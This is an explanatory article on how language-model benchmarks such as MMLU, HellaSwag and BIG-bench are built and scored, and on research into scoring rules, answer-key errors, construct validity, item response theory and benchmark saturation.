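# Benchmark accuracy and the reasons behind correct answers: what MMLU, HellaSwag and BIG-bench measure, and how other evaluations test why a model is right

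## How MMLU, HellaSwag and BIG-bench are built and scored

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. MMLU, HellaSwag and BIG-bench are among the best known. MMLU has exam questions in 57 subjects, HellaSwag has short everyday scenes that need an ending, and BIG-bench has 204 varied tasks. The main result is usually accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. An evaluator checks each answer against a key, without considering how the model reached it.

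In one MMLU question, four daps are worth seven yaps, five yaps are worth three baps, and the test-taker must choose how many daps are worth 42 baps. The options are 28, 21, 40 and 30. The answer is 40, because 42 baps are worth 70 yaps, and 70 yaps are worth 40 daps. A model earns the same point whether it does this conversion, has seen the question and its answer in the web pages it was trained on, or guesses. A blind guess is right one time in four, and a preference for round numbers would narrow the options to 40 and 30.

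These routes can lead to different answers when the question changes. If 42 baps is changed to 63, the correct answer becomes 60. A model that converts the units will still be right, one that has memorized "40" will be wrong, and a preference for round numbers will help only if the new options happen to suit it. Predicting a model's results on new questions therefore requires knowing something about its route as well as its score. Researchers call a route a shortcut if it bypasses the ability the question should test. They also distinguish performance, the observed score, from competence, the underlying ability inferred from it.

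### MMLU: exam questions from 57 subjects

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues built MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), because models kept overtaking people on earlier tests. On GLUE, a 2018 collection of language tasks, models did so in about a year. The earlier tests mostly covered linguistic skill and everyday common sense. Models had learned from all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and many websites, but no existing test measured how much of the specialised material in these sources they could use.

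Graduate and undergraduate students collected MMLU's 15,908 multiple-choice questions by hand from free online sources. These included practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination, which many US universities use for admissions, and for the US Medical Licensing Examination. Each question has one correct answer and three wrong options, called distractors. The questions range from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine, with at least 100 test questions in each subject. Hendrycks and colleagues set aside five questions per subject as worked examples and 1,540 for tuning, which left about 14,000 for the test. Because the questions came from public web pages, a model's training data could already contain them, a problem known as contamination.

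Some items, like the one about daps, take several steps to solve. Others, such as one about how glucose gets into muscle cells, require little more than recall. Hendrycks and colleagues included both kinds because they wanted to test world knowledge and problem solving.

### HellaSwag: everyday scenes and adversarial filtering

HellaSwag tests common sense. In one item, a bearded man talks to a camera and pulls faces. In the correct ending, he holds up a razor and starts to shave. In one wrong ending, he is eating on a ladder, still talking.

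*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) had introduced this format a year earlier, along with adversarial filtering, a procedure for producing the distractors. People scored 88% on SWAG and the best models of the time scored under 60%, but BERT, a language model from Google, soon passed 86%. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) concluded that BERT had mostly learned to recognise the style of the machine-written endings, since it kept much of its accuracy even without the scene. HellaSwag kept the format and repeated the filtering with stronger models.

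The reason for using a machine at all is that people who write wrong answers leave regular traces in their wording, and a model can learn to spot these. Machine-written text has traces too, but a computer can generate it in bulk and throw away the pieces that give themselves away. For HellaSwag the procedure ran as follows:

1. The researchers gathered real text: captions of successive events in videos, from a dataset called ActivityNet, and 80,000 passages from the how-to site WikiHow. Whatever came next in the source became the correct ending.
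2. They trained OpenAI's first GPT model on each source and had it write far more wrong endings than they needed.
3. They gave every scene a handful of these endings (nine for video captions, five for WikiHow) and split the scenes at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing. On the larger part they trained the big version of BERT to pick the real ending out of four.
4. BERT then judged the remaining 20%. Where it easily recognised an ending as generated, the procedure swapped in another one from the pool.
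5. They repeated this with a new random split and a fresh copy of BERT each time, until its accuracy stopped falling. On video captions it ended at 25.5%, which is about chance, and on WikiHow at 41.1%.
6. Finally, crowd workers looked at six endings per scene, one real and five generated, and the researchers replaced the generated ones that seemed realistic. For the video captions this mattered a great deal. People scored only 60% on them before the check and 94% after several rounds.

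The researchers kept the 70,000 scenes on which workers agreed best, 25,000 from ActivityNet and 45,000 from WikiHow. They also tuned the length of the endings. On WikiHow, the filter could push BERT's accuracy down to 35% with one-sentence endings but only to 50% with three-sentence endings, since a longer text offers more chances to detect a flaw. They chose two sentences, a length at which people found the generated endings absurd but BERT often could not tell them from the real ones.

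HellaSwag's distractors are hard for BERT by construction, but they need not be hard for a better model. Zellers and colleagues checked this by filtering with the smaller version of BERT and testing the larger one, which scored 63% on the WikiHow questions. The filter removes the clues that one particular model can detect, and a stronger model may find others.

### BIG-bench and its harder successors

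BIG-bench began in 2020, when a group at Google Research asked other researchers for difficult and diverse tasks that would chart the limits of language models. It had 450 contributors, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* Its full name, Beyond the Imitation Game, refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. In one of the 204 tasks, the model must name the film that a row of emojis describes (the answer is *Finding Nemo*). Others involve three-digit addition, unscrambling the letters of a word, or finding an English equivalent for a Kiswahili proverb. Some tasks are multiple choice, and others require the model to write its own answer.

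That choice of format can change how the results look. Scores rose smoothly with model size on many tasks, but on about 5% of tasks they jumped at some size. The emoji task was one of these. Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (2023) reports that much of the jump became a gradual rise when the organisers made the task multiple choice.

By 2022 the best models beat the average human rater on 65% of BIG-bench tasks, according to *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023). Suzgun and colleagues therefore selected a harder subset, BIG-Bench Hard. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), they dropped tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples or no human baseline, tasks that used neither multiple choice nor exact matching, and tasks on which a model already beat the average rater. That left 23 tasks. Most have 250 questions,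 as a table in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) shows. In one task, the model has to say whether an expression such as "(not True) or False" is true.

BIG-Bench Hard had weaknesses that accuracy alone does not reveal. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, point out that eight of the 23 tasks have only two possible answers, so guessing scores well on them. They also found shortcuts, including one in a task that gives drawing commands and asks which shape they produce. Whenever there are exactly three "line" commands, the answer is "triangle", so a model can answer those questions correctly by counting commands, without working out the shape.

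Kazemi and colleagues replaced each task with a harder one that calls for similar skills. They revised every new task until two Google models both scored below 70% on it, which resembles HellaSwag's filtering, except that people rewrote the tasks. For example, lengthening the true-or-false expressions did not help, because one of the models turned them into a line of Python code and evaluated that. The researchers then replaced some of the "True" and "False" terms with sentences, such as one stating that Ottawa is Canada's capital, so that code alone was no longer enough. They admit that this method ties the benchmark to the failures of the two models they used. If neither model had used Python, an easy task might have stayed in the benchmark.

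### Three scoring rules applied to one question

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, explains in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* that an evaluator can compare the probabilities of the possible answers, or let the model write token by token and read the result. These approaches lead to several scoring rules, and the same model can be marked right on a question under one rule and wrong under another.

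Suppose the question is why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden spoon from the same drawer. The item and the numbers are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Option | Probability of the letter | Probability of the full text | Log-probability per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. It is colder | 0.37 | 0.0080 | −1.61 |
| B. Metal weighs more | 0.08 | 0.0010 | −2.30 |
| C. Metal conducts heat away from the hand faster (correct) | 0.31 | 0.00066 | −0.92 |
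| D. Wood produces its own heat | 0.09 | 0.00008 | −1.89 |

**Probability of the letter.** The prompt contains the question, the four lettered options and the word "Answer:". The evaluator compares the probabilities the model assigns to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token and takes the highest. Here the choice is A, which is wrong. The four probabilities add up to only 0.85, and the rule ignores the rest, so a model can earn the point even when its most likely next token is not an option letter. Hendrycks and colleagues used this method to score GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, on MMLU.

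**Length-normalised probability of the text.** Now the model sees the question without the options, and the evaluator scores each option's text as a continuation. Researchers call this the cloze format. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so evaluators add up logarithms:

ln P(option | question) = Σ ln P(token | question, earlier tokens of the option)

Each extra word lowers this sum, which favours short options. Option A, "It is colder", is about twelve times as probable as the correct answer, C, mainly because A has three words and C has eight. Dividing the sum by the number of words removes this advantage. C then scores −0.92 and A scores −1.61, so the model's answer is C.

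**Generated answer.** The model sees the options and writes its answer as free text. Suppose it writes that both spoons are equally warm, that metal draws heat out of the hand faster, and that the third option is therefore right. A program searches this text for a pattern such as "the answer is" followed by a letter. Because the response doesn't give a letter, the program records no answer and the model gets zero points, even though a human reader would mark the response correct.

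There are several ways to normalise, too. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) lists division by the number of tokens or by the number of bytes, which does not depend on how a given model cuts up text. Another method subtracts the log-probability the option has without the question:

ln P(option | question) − ln P(option | "Answer:")

This addresses a problem that *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) describes: a phrase can be probable because it is common in the language, whether or not it answers the question. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) compared four scoring variants on 15 models. On HellaSwag, dividing by the number of characters gave the best score for every model, but no variant was best on all ten benchmarks tested.

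The cloze format is useful for small models that have only learned to continue text, because they often cannot handle lettered options and so score near chance when answering by letter. Stronger models can use the letters, and the cloze format tends to understate their ability. It also does not work for options such as "none of the above", which make sense only next to the other options.

### How prompts and answer extraction move the score

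Evaluators usually put a few solved examples before the question, a technique called few-shot prompting. For MMLU, the standard is five examples from the same subject. They show the model what kind of answer to give. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU with examples and about 37.7% without.

A prompt can also ask for a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) suggests that this helps most with large models and hard problems that take several steps. An evaluator then can't read the answer from the letter predicted right after the prompt, because the answer comes after the reasoning.

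Such choices have large effects. In 2023 users noticed that LLaMA-65B, an open model from Meta, scored far lower on Hugging Face's public leaderboard than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face compared three programs that compute MMLU scores. One compared the probabilities of the option letters and gave LLaMA-65B 63.6%. Another had the model generate a letter and gave it 63.7%. The leaderboard's program used the probability of the letter together with the full option text and gave it 48.8%. That program also ranked LLaMA-65B below Falcon-40B, while the other two ranked it above. The two letter-based programs stayed within 2.5 points of each other on all eight models tested, so most of the discrepancy came from scoring the full text.

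Prompting can also reverse a ranking. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, criticise a Google announcement for comparing Gemini Ultra's 90.04% on MMLU, reached with a special chain-of-thought method, with GPT-4's score from ordinary five-shot prompting. With five-shot prompting, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below the 86.4% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4. When Mai and Liang retested 25 models with standard prompts, their results differed from the developers' figures by up to five points. They had the models generate the letter of their answer, partly because some companies no longer give outsiders access to token probabilities. Claude 3 tended to reply in full sentences until they told it to answer with a single letter.

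*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of answer extraction. It tested eight models on 5,700 MMLU questions with four kinds of prompt and compared three ways of finding the answer: letter probabilities, a search for fixed text patterns, and xFinder, a small language model trained to pick out the option the model chose. Four people read 1,000 of the responses and recorded which option, if any, the model had chosen.

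When the prompt required a fixed format, every method agreed well with the human readers. On Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is scaled here so that 100 is perfect agreement, pattern search scored 97.9 and letter probabilities scored 94.1. When the models could write freely, the score for letter probabilities fell to 74.7. With chain of thought, the score for pattern search fell to 84.3. Pattern search found no answer in about 8% of the chain-of-thought responses, and about 11% of those for science and mathematics.

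These failures can hide a real difference. When pattern search marked the answers, the models averaged 57.6% with chain of thought and 57.7% with a fixed format. On the same responses, xFinder gave averages of 60.3% and 58.0%, so chain of thought did help, but pattern search missed the gain.

xFinder has a fault of its own, which matters more for the question of why an answer is right. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 responses in which the reasoning supported one option and the last line named another. A careful reader would call these invalid. The better version of xFinder flagged 1.9% of them and assigned a letter to the rest. All eight models in the study were small, with 1 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Larger models follow format instructions more reliably, so the share of missed answers is probably lower for them. But an extractor that overlooks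 contradictions will do so whatever model wrote the text.

*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) scored six small Norwegian models under two defensible setups. Both used five examples, but they differed in question format, normalisation and how they combined tasks. The two rankings were largely reversed, with a rank correlation of −0.6 (1 means the same order and −1 the exact opposite), and the model that came first under one setup came last under the other. A developer who used these scores to choose training data would have made opposite choices depending on the setup.

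### Scores at launch and since

When MMLU appeared in 2020, most models scored near 25%, the score expected from guessing. GPT-3 reached 43.9%, and UnifiedQA, a smaller model with extra training on other question sets, reached 48.9%. Crowd workers without special training got 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%, using the 95th-percentile score on each underlying exam and an educated guess where they had no data. By mid-2024, several leading models scored about 88%.

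On HellaSwag, BERT initially scored 47.3%, compared with 95.6% for people (a majority vote of five crowd workers). Zellers and colleagues extrapolated that reaching human-level accuracy would take more than 100,000 years of computing on one graphics processor unless methods improved. Models reached that level within a few years. In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen-2.5 32B, a mid-sized open model, with two scoring methods. It scored 92% when it saw all the options and generated an answer, and 84% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the endings. OLMo-2, a model of the same size, scored 86% and 87%, so which of the two models ranks higher depends on the scoring method.

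BIG-Bench Hard was built from tasks on which no model had beaten the average human rater. By early 2025 the best models scored over 90%, and Kazemi and colleagues note that it had disappeared from the latest model reports. On their own BIG-Bench Extra Hard, OpenAI's o3-mini led at the launch in February 2025 with 54.2% of all questions correct, or 44.8% by the official measure. That measure is the harmonic mean of the task accuracies, which pulls the result towards a model's worst tasks. Accuracies of 90% and 10% have an ordinary average of 50% but a harmonic mean of 18%. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, answered more questions correctly than any general-purpose model in the comparison, but it ranked below two of them by harmonic mean because it failed almost completely on some tasks. BIG-Bench Extra Hard was still in use in September 2026, for instance in *Training Specialist Models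 without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), but o3-mini is now many model generations old, so its score is a poor guide to how current systems perform.

Researchers now largely use newer benchmarks to compare the strongest models. In June 2024 Hugging Face removed HellaSwag and the original MMLU from its leaderboard. *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that models had reached the human baseline on both and that some models showed signs of contamination. The replacements included MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Dan Hendrycks, the first author of the MMLU paper, initiated Humanity's Last Exam because existing tests had become too easy. It came out in January 2025 and has 2,500 questions from specialists around the world.

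### Behavioural evaluation

All the scores so far come from behavioural evaluation, which judges a model by its outputs alone, whether one answer or a pattern of answers. Token probabilities count as outputs here because an evaluator can read them without knowing how the model computed them.

Behavioural evaluation can do more than count correct answers. Many tests of why a model is right also examine only its outputs, but they differ from MMLU in which outputs they collect and compare. Ananya describes two in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*. Erik Arakelyan and colleagues took sentence pairs that models had judged correctly, reworded one sentence without changing its meaning, and asked again. On material outside the training data, models changed up to 58% of their decisions. Nouha Dziri's team had models multiply numbers and checked each intermediate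 result. Some final answers were right even though the steps leading to them were wrong.

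## What an average score measures

Suppose a model picks the right ending for 92% of HellaSwag's scenes. It is tempting to conclude that the model has common sense, but that conclusion depends on a chain of claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. The model chose the ending in the answer key for 92% of these scenes.
2. It would do about as well on new scenes from the same video captions and how-to articles.
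3. It would also do about as well on scenes from elsewhere, such as novels or phone calls, and in other formats, such as writing the ending itself.
4. It does well because it has common sense.

Ordinary statistics can support the claim about new scenes of the same kind. On a test of 10,000 scenes, the sampling error for a score of 92% is about half a point either way, and a longer test would reduce it. But more scenes of the same kind would not show whether the model can handle phone calls or whether it uses common sense to answer. With HellaSwag there is reason to doubt both. Qwen-2.5 32B's score changed with the scoring method, and the audit by Chizhov and colleagues also found that models often give the same answer when the scene is removed.

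A construct is a property that nobody can observe directly, such as common sense. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for traits such as personality.

In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a chapter of a 2026 textbook, Sang Truong and Sanmi Koyejo adopt a strict definition from Denny Borsboom. A test is valid for a construct if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They imagine a coding benchmark whose questions come from a popular tutorial site, and the top models are the ones that had the site in their training data. The benchmark passes every internal check and repeat runs give almost the same ranking, but the ranking reflects memory of particular solutions rather than coding ability.

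Validity can fail because a test is too narrow, as when a "reasoning" benchmark contains only arithmetic word problems. It can also fail because something else affects the scores, such as a preference for option A. Truong and Koyejo write the score of model i on question j as

Y_ij = λ_j θ_i + γ_j N_i + z_ij

Here θ is the ability of interest, N is the unwanted influence, and λ and γ are how strongly the question depends on θ and N. z is whatever is specific to that question. Averaging over many questions makes the z terms cancel out. N remains because it shifts the results of many questions in the same direction, so adding more questions with the same flaw does not reduce the bias.

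### The case against benchmarks of general ability

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues argue that no fixed dataset can measure a general ability such as language understanding. The title refers to a Sesame Street story in which Grover visits a museum that is supposed to hold everything in the world, but whose rooms, including the Small Hall and the Carrot Room, follow no system.

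Shared datasets with a common scoring rule became popular in the 1980s, in speech recognition and machine translation. These were narrow, practical tasks that people wanted done, so a test only had to resemble the task. Later benchmarks kept the shared data and scoring rule but were no longer tied to a practical task. Raji and colleagues examine two of these later benchmarks, GLUE and the image collection ImageNet.

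GLUE began with 30 proposals, gathered by informally asking colleagues for ideas. These were narrowed down mainly on practical grounds, such as licences, file formats and whether models still had room to improve. The final set did not cover linguistic skills systematically, and it had no test of pragmatics, which is how people mean more than their literal words. It also mixed skill in English, which is fairly self-contained, with knowledge of the world, which is open-ended. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words that linguists had built for other purposes. The categories range from individual dog breeds to "New Zealand beach".

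Raji and colleagues accept that GLUE can show whether a model carries a skill from one of its tasks to another, but deny that this amounts to general language understanding. The same criticism applies to the newer MMLU and BIG-bench, which were not based on a theory of what knowledge or reasoning is. MMLU consists of questions that were free online, and BIG-bench consists of tasks that contributors chose to submit.

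Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and a defender could argue that the collections must therefore have something general in common, even without a theory of what it is. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) found that in results published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, gains on one benchmark usually came with gains on others of the same type. But as Stanford AIMS Lab points out, such correlations could come from one general ability or from several separate abilities that rise together, and the scores alone cannot show which. Separate abilities are quite plausible for language models, since a larger model with more training data gets better at many unrelated things at once. The objection therefore weakens the case for the label "general understanding" more than the case for using these tests to compare models.

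### How 445 benchmarks support their claims

Raji and colleagues argued from two cases, while Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked at the field as a whole in *Measuring what Matters*. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to narrow these to 522. Then 29 experts read those and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For every paper, the experts answered the same questions about what it set out to measure, which tasks and scoring it used, and how it supported its claims.

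Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability they were testing, but 47.8% of these definitions were contested, meaning that the term, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Data that happened to be available supplied all the questions for 12.3% of the benchmarks and some of the questions for another 27.0%. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Just over half (53.4%) gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and this could be as little as an author's argument that the design better captured what users want.

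Data chosen for convenience can mislead even when every question is sound. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score is weak evidence of how well a language model handles problems with large numbers, where such models have more trouble.

They make eight recommendations. Benchmark authors should:

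- define the ability and say what the definition leaves out;
- keep other demands, such as a strict output format, from affecting the score;
- sample questions so that they represent the whole task;
- report the limits of any data they reuse;
- check for contamination and hold some questions back;
- report uncertainty when comparing models;
- study the errors, to see whether models fail for lack of the ability or for some other reason;
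- explain why the benchmark is a valid measure.

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, as an example. Its questions are new and varied, and its developers gave their model a calculator because arithmetic slips could hide good reasoning. But the developers did not analyse errors, and later models scored markedly lower on a fresh set of similar questions, which suggests contamination. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school maths, but they are more cautious about treating it as a test of logical reasoning.

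The review's percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read a sample of 46 papers independently, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covers only conference papers, so it omits benchmarks that companies publish themselves.

### Errors in MMLU's answer key

Even the claim that a model's answers were correct depends on the answer key. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts recheck 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject, and found errors in more than 9% of them. After adjusting for the number of questions in each subject, they estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error.

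In virology the figure was 57%, and about a third of the questions had the wrong answer in the key. Many of these questions were easy, so the answers were probably miscopied from the textbook. In one formal logic question, (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C is marked correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C is marked wrong, although they mean the same thing. An econometrics question refers to "equation 16" without including it. In some college chemistry questions, the second line of the question became option A, and the real option D was lost. Law questions often do not specify which country's law applies.

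Wrong answer keys limit how high a model can score. If the key were wrong for all of the 6.49% of questions that are faulty, a model that knew every answer would score 93.5%. The real maximum is higher because some faulty questions are only unclear or have two right answers, and the model would sometimes match the key on those. Several leading models scored about 88% in mid-2024, so errors in the benchmark could account for up to about half of the 12 points they missed.

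Faulty questions can also reverse a ranking. Suppose again that every faulty question has a wrong key, and that two invented models take the test. The first answers 95% of sound questions correctly and never matches a wrong key, so it scores 0.95 × 93.51 = 88.8%. The second answers 92% of sound questions correctly but has memorised half of the wrong keys, so it ranks higher, with a score of 0.92 × 93.51 + 0.5 × 6.49 = 89.3%.

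Gema and colleagues found that in professional law and formal logic, models matched the answer key about as often on faulty questions as on sound ones, or more often. They suggest that the models had seen these questions in training. That explanation is reasonable for formal logic, but there is a simpler one for law. If a question's only fault is that it does not name the United States, a model that assumes American law will give the expected answer without having seen the question before.

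The audit also reports large changes in rank once the faulty questions are removed. In virology, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rises from eighth among ten models to a tie for first with three others. The audit gives the rise as 16th to first, but its earlier rank counts all models on a public leaderboard and its later one counts only those ten. Only 43 of the 100 virology questions were sound, so the best score (93%) and the worst (86%) differ by just three questions. The rise in scores is much stronger evidence than the change in rank. All ten models scored between 55% and 60% on the original virology questions and at least 86% on the sound ones, so most of their apparent ignorance of virology was due to a faulty answer key.

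### What an average hides

A perfect key would still leave the problem of averaging. Here are two invented models with the same number of questions in each subject:

| Subject | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Professional law | 95% | 65% |
| Professional medicine | 90% | 70% |
| College physics | 70% | 90% |
| Abstract algebra | 65% | 95% |
| **Average** | **80%** | **80%** |

A and B have the same average, so a law firm could not use it to choose between them, even though B would make seven times as many errors on legal questions. The average also depends on the mix of questions. With twice as many law questions, the same models would score 83% (A) and 77% (B).

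In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) describe a real system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall. It was wrong for 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. They also object that a plain average across BIG-bench gives a task on understanding sports the same weight as one on causal reasoning.

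Burnell and colleagues ask researchers to publish the result for every question, along with the question's relevant features. They cite an earlier finding that only 4% of papers at top AI venues reported their results in full. With full results, anyone could regroup them to check, for instance, whether a model does better when the correct option is the longest. Examining individual results can reveal systems that are right for the wrong reason. One image classifier recognised ships and horses very well, but an analysis of individual pictures showed that it relied on backgrounds and on watermarks naming the source.

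Breaking results down by feature takes a lot of labelling work, and anyone who splits a dataset into enough small groups will find some striking difference by chance. Burnell and colleagues recommend choosing the important features in advance and correcting for the number of comparisons.

In *Position*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduce OpenEval, a public collection of question-level results. For individual MMLU questions, they correlated models' success on the question with their scores on all the others. The correlation was 0.84 for one question, as expected if stronger models do better. For another it was −0.45, so stronger models were more likely to be marked wrong. An error in the answer key would produce this pattern, which an average score would not show.

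### Item response theory

Item response theory turns that kind of check into a full statistical model. It comes from the study of human exams, and it estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together, from a table of right and wrong answers. In a common version, the probability that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

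The difficulty b is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. Suppose a weak model has θ = −1, a strong one has θ = 1, and the question has difficulty 0. If a = 2, the weak model succeeds 12% of the time and the strong one 88%. If a = 0.3, the figures are 43% and 57%, so the question does little to distinguish the two models. If a is negative, stronger models do worse on the question.

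Accuracy gives every question the same weight. Two-parameter item response theory gives more weight to questions with high discrimination, which separate stronger models from weaker ones more sharply, so two models with the same number of correct answers can receive different ability estimates.

Researchers also use the approach to find errors without rereading thousands of questions. In *Fantastic Bugs*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) look for questions with answer patterns that would be very unlikely if the benchmark measured a single ability, and pass these to experts. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the 50 most suspicious questions were flawed. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) applies a related method to the answers of 114 models on about 21,000 questions, and 95% of the 200 questions it ranked most suspicious were likely mislabelled. These rates cover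 only the most suspicious questions, so they do not show how many errors the methods miss. A flawed question that strong and weak models answer equally badly would be hard to find this way.

In a school exam, thousands of people may answer a few dozen questions, while benchmarks often have far more questions than models. Many models also share training data or descend from one another, so they are not independent test-takers. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warn that benchmark results often don't fit the assumptions of the standard estimation methods for item response theory.

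### Several abilities in one benchmark

A single θ makes sense only if a benchmark measures one thing. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI released in September 2026, drops that assumption. It uses a multidimensional version of the theory, in which each model has several abilities and each question can depend on any of them. With two abilities, the usual formula is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)))

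where a₁ and a₂ are the question's dependence on each ability and d sets its difficulty.

Ai2's researchers fitted their statistical model to the results of 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions. The questions came from six reasoning benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, and ten safety benchmarks. The data given to the statistical model did not include these reasoning and safety labels. The analysis produced two main dimensions, which matched general reasoning and safety, and repeating it from scratch produced the same two. Most benchmarks aligned with the dimension that matched their label. MMLU-Pro, for instance, had a correlation of 0.97 with the reasoning dimension.

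Developers use BBQ to test for social bias and usually list it under safety, but its scores had a correlation of 0.85 with reasoning and −0.06 with safety. One of its questions describes a grandson and a grandfather trying to book an Uber. To avoid an ageist assumption, a model has to keep track of who is who and notice what the text leaves open. A weak model can fail because it can't follow the text, whether or not it has learned a stereotype about old people.

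*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) also reached this result, by comparing how 56 benchmarks rank models. Rankings by BBQ accuracy resembled those from reasoning benchmarks more than those from other bias benchmarks. In general, benchmarks of similar design produced similar rankings, even when they were supposed to measure different things. BBQ has a separate bias score, which developers report less often, so the BBQ result is mainly a reason not to use its accuracy as a measure of fairness.

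Other benchmarks test different abilities in different questions. In WildJailbreak, results on harmful requests followed the safety dimension, while results on harmless requests that look suspicious followed reasoning. In HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests, results on requests for copyrighted song lyrics were much less related to safety than results on the rest. On WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge, better reasoning went with a lower score (a correlation of −0.89), because Ai2 counts failing to give the dangerous answer as success, so a model can look safe because it knows little.

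These dimensions depend on which benchmarks are included. Ten safety benchmarks and six reasoning benchmarks produced the dimensions of safety and reasoning, but a different collection might split reasoning into mathematics and reading. Ai2 also found that the plain average was slightly better than this method at ranking models by their results on randomly chosen new questions.

### Saturation and mastery

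An average also becomes less useful as models approach the top of the scale. Researchers speak of saturation when the best models score near a benchmark's ceiling and can no longer be told apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured it for 60 text benchmarks. They take the accuracy of the best model, s₁, and of the fifth-best, s₅, and compute

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n_eff]

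R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

R is the gap between the two models divided by its standard error. If the gap is small compared with the expected noise, R is near 0 and S is near 1. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when S is at least 0.9.

Most of the difficulty is in n_eff, the effective number of questions. The textbook formula would use the real number, n. Akhtar and colleagues use its square root by default, so that a few huge benchmarks don't come out as unsaturated merely because they are huge. On a test the size of MMLU, with 14,042 questions, suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90%. The result depends almost entirely on this choice:

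| Effective number of questions | Standard error of the gap | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (size ignored) | 40 points | 0.05 | 0.998 |
| 118.5 (square root, the default) | 3.7 points | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| 14,042 (full size) | 0.34 points | 5.9 | almost 0 |

With the default, the benchmark counts as highly saturated. With the full size, the same two scores are nearly six standard errors apart, which leaves no doubt that the models differ on questions like these. Something in between could be justified, because the textbook error covers only the choice of questions, and changes in prompt or scoring can also move a result by several points. But the square root is not based on any measurement of that extra noise.

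When Akhtar and colleagues switched from the square root to the full number, the order of the 60 benchmarks stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated. With the default, 29 of the 60 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high.

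The formula also does not account for how close scores are to the maximum. If the top models scored 32% and 30% on the same test, S would be 0.90, higher than for 92% and 90%, even though the models fail most of the questions. Akhtar and colleagues call this case stagnation, but the index does not distinguish it from saturation. Conversely, they list BIG-Bench Hard as unsaturated, although the best models had passed 90% on it by early 2025.

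Deveci and Ataman use a simpler rule, counting a benchmark as saturated once any model reaches 80%. By that rule, 27 of the 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used were saturated by 2025. Almost all the rest dated from 2024 or 2025. A fixed threshold avoids the problem of sample size but does not account for whether the top models still differ.

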